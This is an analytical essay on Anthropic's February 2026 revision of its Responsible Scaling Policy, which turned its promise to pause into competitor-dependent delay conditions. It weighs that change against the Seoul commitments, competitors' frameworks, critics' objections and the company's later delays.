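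The page's later contents mostly support Clark. By Anthropic's own account in the July 2026 version, the company still shares information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum and does research on discriminatory outputs, the two activities whose promises had disappeared. The page labels most topics with related pledges, such as the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct. Although the page also has a separate list of pledges, the labels leave out the 2023 White House commitments. A reader who relied on the labels would not learn that Anthropic had once promised the White House to do this work.

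### The Responsible Scaling Policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic made a far more important change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set levels of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, that became stricter as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the pause would have applied to both development and deployment.

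The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor bringing the world close to catastrophe. A footnote in the October 2024 version went further, letting Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Still, the normal rule was that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

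Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the versions before it.

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, and promises to delay only in certain situations |
| Competitors' conduct | Matters only in exceptional cases | Decides whether the promise to delay applies |
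| Future safeguards | Required controls for each safety level | A convincing argument that the risk is low |
| Reporting on risk | Mainly when Anthropic tests or releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

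The difference is largest for the most powerful models in the policy, those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using it or stealing its weights. Its own plan is to attempt ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, examine the model's behaviour, and publish the results for outside review. Completing this plan would not guarantee that Anthropic could make the argument it recommends.

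What remains of the promise to stop is in an appendix. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, one of these highly capable models and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

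Suppose Anthropic, a careful competitor and a careless one are all about to finish highly capable models. The careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay, because one applies only if Anthropic is alone in the lead and the other only if all its competitors are safe. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, and acknowledges that it will often have too little information to be sure.

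The company took on some new duties in exchange. It must have outsiders review about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, and it must give most staff the unredacted risk reports. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of the board, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on competitors' risks for its justification. Outsiders can now check more of Anthropic's procedures, though those procedures constrain its final decision less than before.

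Anthropic has kept revising the policy, issuing versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between April and May 2026. It published a marked-up copy with each version, so readers can see what changed.

### Whether the policy still meets the Seoul promise

The Seoul promise to stop when a model's risks exceed the company's own thresholds has no exception for companies with careless competitors.

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic could find that a model had passed a capability threshold, have no strong argument that the model was safe, and still go ahead because a competitor was about to release something just as dangerous. If its board and trust approved and it published its reasoning, Anthropic would have followed its own policy but, on a plain reading, broken the Seoul promise.

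Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text allows companies' approaches to evolve if they explain the changes, as it did at length. But permission to change how a company meets its commitments does not obviously allow it to drop the most important one. Anthropic could also argue that each company decides which risks are intolerable, and that it counts only the danger its model adds to what competitors have already released. That argument is harder to reconcile with the Seoul wording, which refers to severe risks "posed by a model or system", not to how much one model adds to the world's total risk.

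A company can also keep a promise that its own policy doesn't repeat. Anthropic has not renounced the Seoul commitments, and its Transparency Hub still listed them beside the policy in July 2026. In February, the company wrote that it was preparing for a situation in which it would have to pause while less careful developers went ahead, but that this situation had "not yet arisen".

The new text therefore seems to fall short of what Anthropic agreed to in Seoul, but this doesn't show that the company has built or released a model it should have held back. METR counted the previous version among the few frameworks with thresholds and both kinds of halting condition, but it would be generous to count version 3.0 among them.

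### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) published a long explanation on the day of the change, saying the policy had worked in some respects. It said the need to comply had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost.

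Other parts had disappointed Anthropic. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

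Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured growth and competitiveness over regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could provide alone. It cited a study by the research institute RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

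Anthropic gives most weight to competition in the new policy. It argues that if a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

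The argument about competition is reasonable up to a point, but it applied equally in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic and there was no binding law to rely on. Anthropic says it expected then that governments would step in before the hardest safeguards were needed, which partly explains why it made the promise anyway. The original promise was therefore partly a bet on regulation, which few of its readers would have guessed.

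### The critics

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be trusted, because if the developer best known for caution would not bind itself, the rest were unlikely to. Heidy Khlaaf argues in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, and is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

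The criticism returned in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, explains that the organisers were referring to the February policy change and that they also accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

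Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the founder of a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. People with such different views are unlikely to share one objection. They could sign only the whole text, as with the White House commitments, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many minded the loss of the pause.

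"Quietly" also seems an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced with a new policy, a list of changes and an essay. But the signatories are partly right, because the essay never uses the word "pause", so a reader unfamiliar with the old policy could finish it without learning that Anthropic had dropped its best-known promise.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces his exchange with the campaigner Nathan Calvin, who had listed nine reasons to doubt the company, including the new policy. Amodei said the change was needed for flexibility, admitted mistakes on other points, and listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. These included supporting California's SB 53, filtering biological requests aggressively, delaying its Mythos model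 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. It had also fought the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic no real choice.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's competitors had less to retract, because several had already worded their commitments to let them do less if other firms did less. These wordings differ considerably in how much they permit.

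| Company | Operative words | What they permit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "we may adjust our requirements" | Weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Not applying its own measures if other developers have none |
| Meta | What a model would "uniquely enable" | Treating a dangerous ability as less serious if people can get it elsewhere |
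| xAI | "may utilize" | Not applying its thresholds, whatever competitors do |
| Anthropic, from 2026 | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Going ahead once a competitor is close behind |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, and set four conditions for using it. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The public announcement is the most useful condition to an outsider. The fourth condition guarantees very little if the competitor has no safeguards.

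Google DeepMind's clause, from the February 2025 version of its framework, is broader. It applies if other developers have not adopted similar measures, even if no competitor has released anything dangerous. The company also described some of its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, a year before Anthropic divided its own policy in a similar way.

Meta's wording affects whether a model meets the threshold rather than how Meta responds. A model that could help someone carry out an attack would not "uniquely" enable it if an equally capable model were already available. Meta also limited its security measures to what was "commercially practicable", which could let it skip almost any expensive measure. xAI seems to have no equally explicit clause about competitors, but it has little need for one because it says only that it may use its thresholds.

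The Seoul text provides no basis for any of these clauses, although all of these companies signed it. In Europe, the AI Office limits such clauses, so they may be less useful than they appear, except to Meta, which didn't sign the code.

A clause of this kind makes it easier for a company to back out later. Suppose a company would lose 12 units of value by delaying a model's release, and 20 in reputation by breaking an unconditional promise to delay. It would then choose to delay. If it had written an exception into the promise, critics would find it harder to accuse the company of breaking its word. Going ahead might then lose it only 5, so it would release the model.

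A careful company might still want the exception, since it would gain nothing from stopping if a worse model was about to do the same harm. The clause is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. It also makes a company's later record harder to interpret, because a developer that keeps a promise containing an exception may never have been much restricted by it. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly invoked its clause, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite having it.

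### What the manner of an exit reveals

Openly withdrawing from a commitment harms a company's reputation, while withdrawing quietly does so only if somebody notices, in which case the company may also look dishonest. Suppose an open withdrawal does 10 units of damage, and a quiet one does 15 if discovered. Withdrawing quietly then does less damage on average if the chance of discovery is below two in three. A quiet withdrawal therefore suggests that the company expected criticism and thought it had a fair chance of avoiding it.

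However, a company that expects no criticism also has no reason to announce a change. Anthropic's staff would have edited the web page in March 2025 without a press release whether they thought they were tidying it or wanted to hide the change. A quiet change is much more suspicious when the company knew people cared about what it was changing.

Withdrawing openly is more candid, but how much candour it shows depends on whether the company could have hidden the change. Anthropic could not realistically have hidden its February change, because it publishes its policy, journalists read it, and dozens of researchers compare each version with the last. In that position, even a company that cared nothing for candour would have announced the change and given its own reasons. Anthropic's explanation deserves credit mainly for its detail, including the admission that tests could not settle whether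 a model was dangerous.

It is also unclear how much a firm loses by openly withdrawing from a commitment. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* gives Anthropic's valuation as $380 billion in early 2026, around the time of the policy change. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic went public that November at $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering ever. Investors had many other reasons to value the company more highly, but they evidently did not punish it much for dropping its pause commitment.

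Openness also gives outsiders only limited power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part definition of accountability: others can see what an organisation does, it has to justify itself to a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. Anthropic made the February change public and gave its reasons, but nobody outside the company had the power to reject it. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its own board approves them after consulting the trust.

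### A change in the firm or in its circumstances

Dropping a promise is stronger evidence that a company is careless if its circumstances haven't changed. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and in an ordinary year 5% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones drop a promise. A company that drops one has a 20% chance of being careful. If competition suddenly intensifies and 60% of careful companies and 75% of careless ones drop it, the chance is 44%, not far below the initial 50%. This is why the American banks' joint exit from their climate alliance revealed little about any one bank.

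The change of US administration explains the timing of Anthropic's website edit much better than the timing of its policy change, which came 13 months after Trump took office. It also can't account for everything that companies rewrote in this period. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Some of that happened under Biden. Four competitors moving the same way over two years suggests a common cause, such as the value of defence contracts or a growing belief that the military needed AI, more than a separate change of character at each company.

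A company can also abandon part of a position and accept some losses to defend the rest. Anthropic gave up its general ban on military work, but then fought the Pentagon rather than drop its remaining limits.

Companies under the same pressures moved in different directions. In the same index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Ranks are a crude measure, since a company can fall because others improved, and the index covers much more than pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers of open models. But when one company retreats and a similar one doesn't, their own priorities probably explain more than the pressures they share.

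SB 53 is binding, but it did not replace the part of the old policy that Anthropic dropped, because it doesn't require a pause at any particular point. The law had taken effect eight weeks before Anthropic's change, and the company had already written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet it. Calvin complained that this framework had no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

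Perhaps the best explanation is that the promise had become harder to keep. In 2023, Anthropic's models were far from the abilities that would have required the most demanding safeguards, so a promise to pause required almost no sacrifice. By 2026 some models had come close to its thresholds, and Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. The company could have abandoned the promise without much change in its values or its competitors' behaviour. Outsiders had never seen what it would do when keeping the promise was likely to hurt its interests. If this is right, the original pledge was weaker evidence than it looked, and the same caution applies to every promise about models that nobody has yet built.

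### Anthropic's conduct since the change

Anthropic kept delaying models after it no longer had to, which suggests it was still willing to make sacrifices for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had also begun working with outside evaluators who have access like that of employees. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

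A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if leading American developers are, as Amodei wrote, "rarely more than a few months apart". The old policy might also have required such a delay, since securing a model's weights was one of the safeguards that had to be ready in time. This supports Anthropic's claim that it wanted flexibility rather than permission to stop trying.

However, the delay came after circumstances had changed again, this time in favour of caution. Amodei announced it 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's statement, when the incoming Congress was likely to regulate AI. He was also asking for a law that would slow his competitors. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to give something up in November 2026, but a company that simply adapts to political conditions might have done the same.

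A delay while competitors were speeding up and politicians weren't watching would be more convincing. So would internal records from February, if a court case or former employees made them public, showing whether the company was planning to release a particular model that the old policy would have blocked. In the meantime, the risk reports provide some evidence. In October 2026, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary. If Anthropic acknowledged a high risk in a later report and went ahead because of its competitors, outsiders would learn why it had wanted the new policy.

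If Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise because of weak regulation and reckless competitors, as it says, it should be willing to promise more as those conditions improve. Amodei has said that Anthropic hopes to formalise its recent measures over time. One of them is an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. For now, Anthropic is free to drop that wait.
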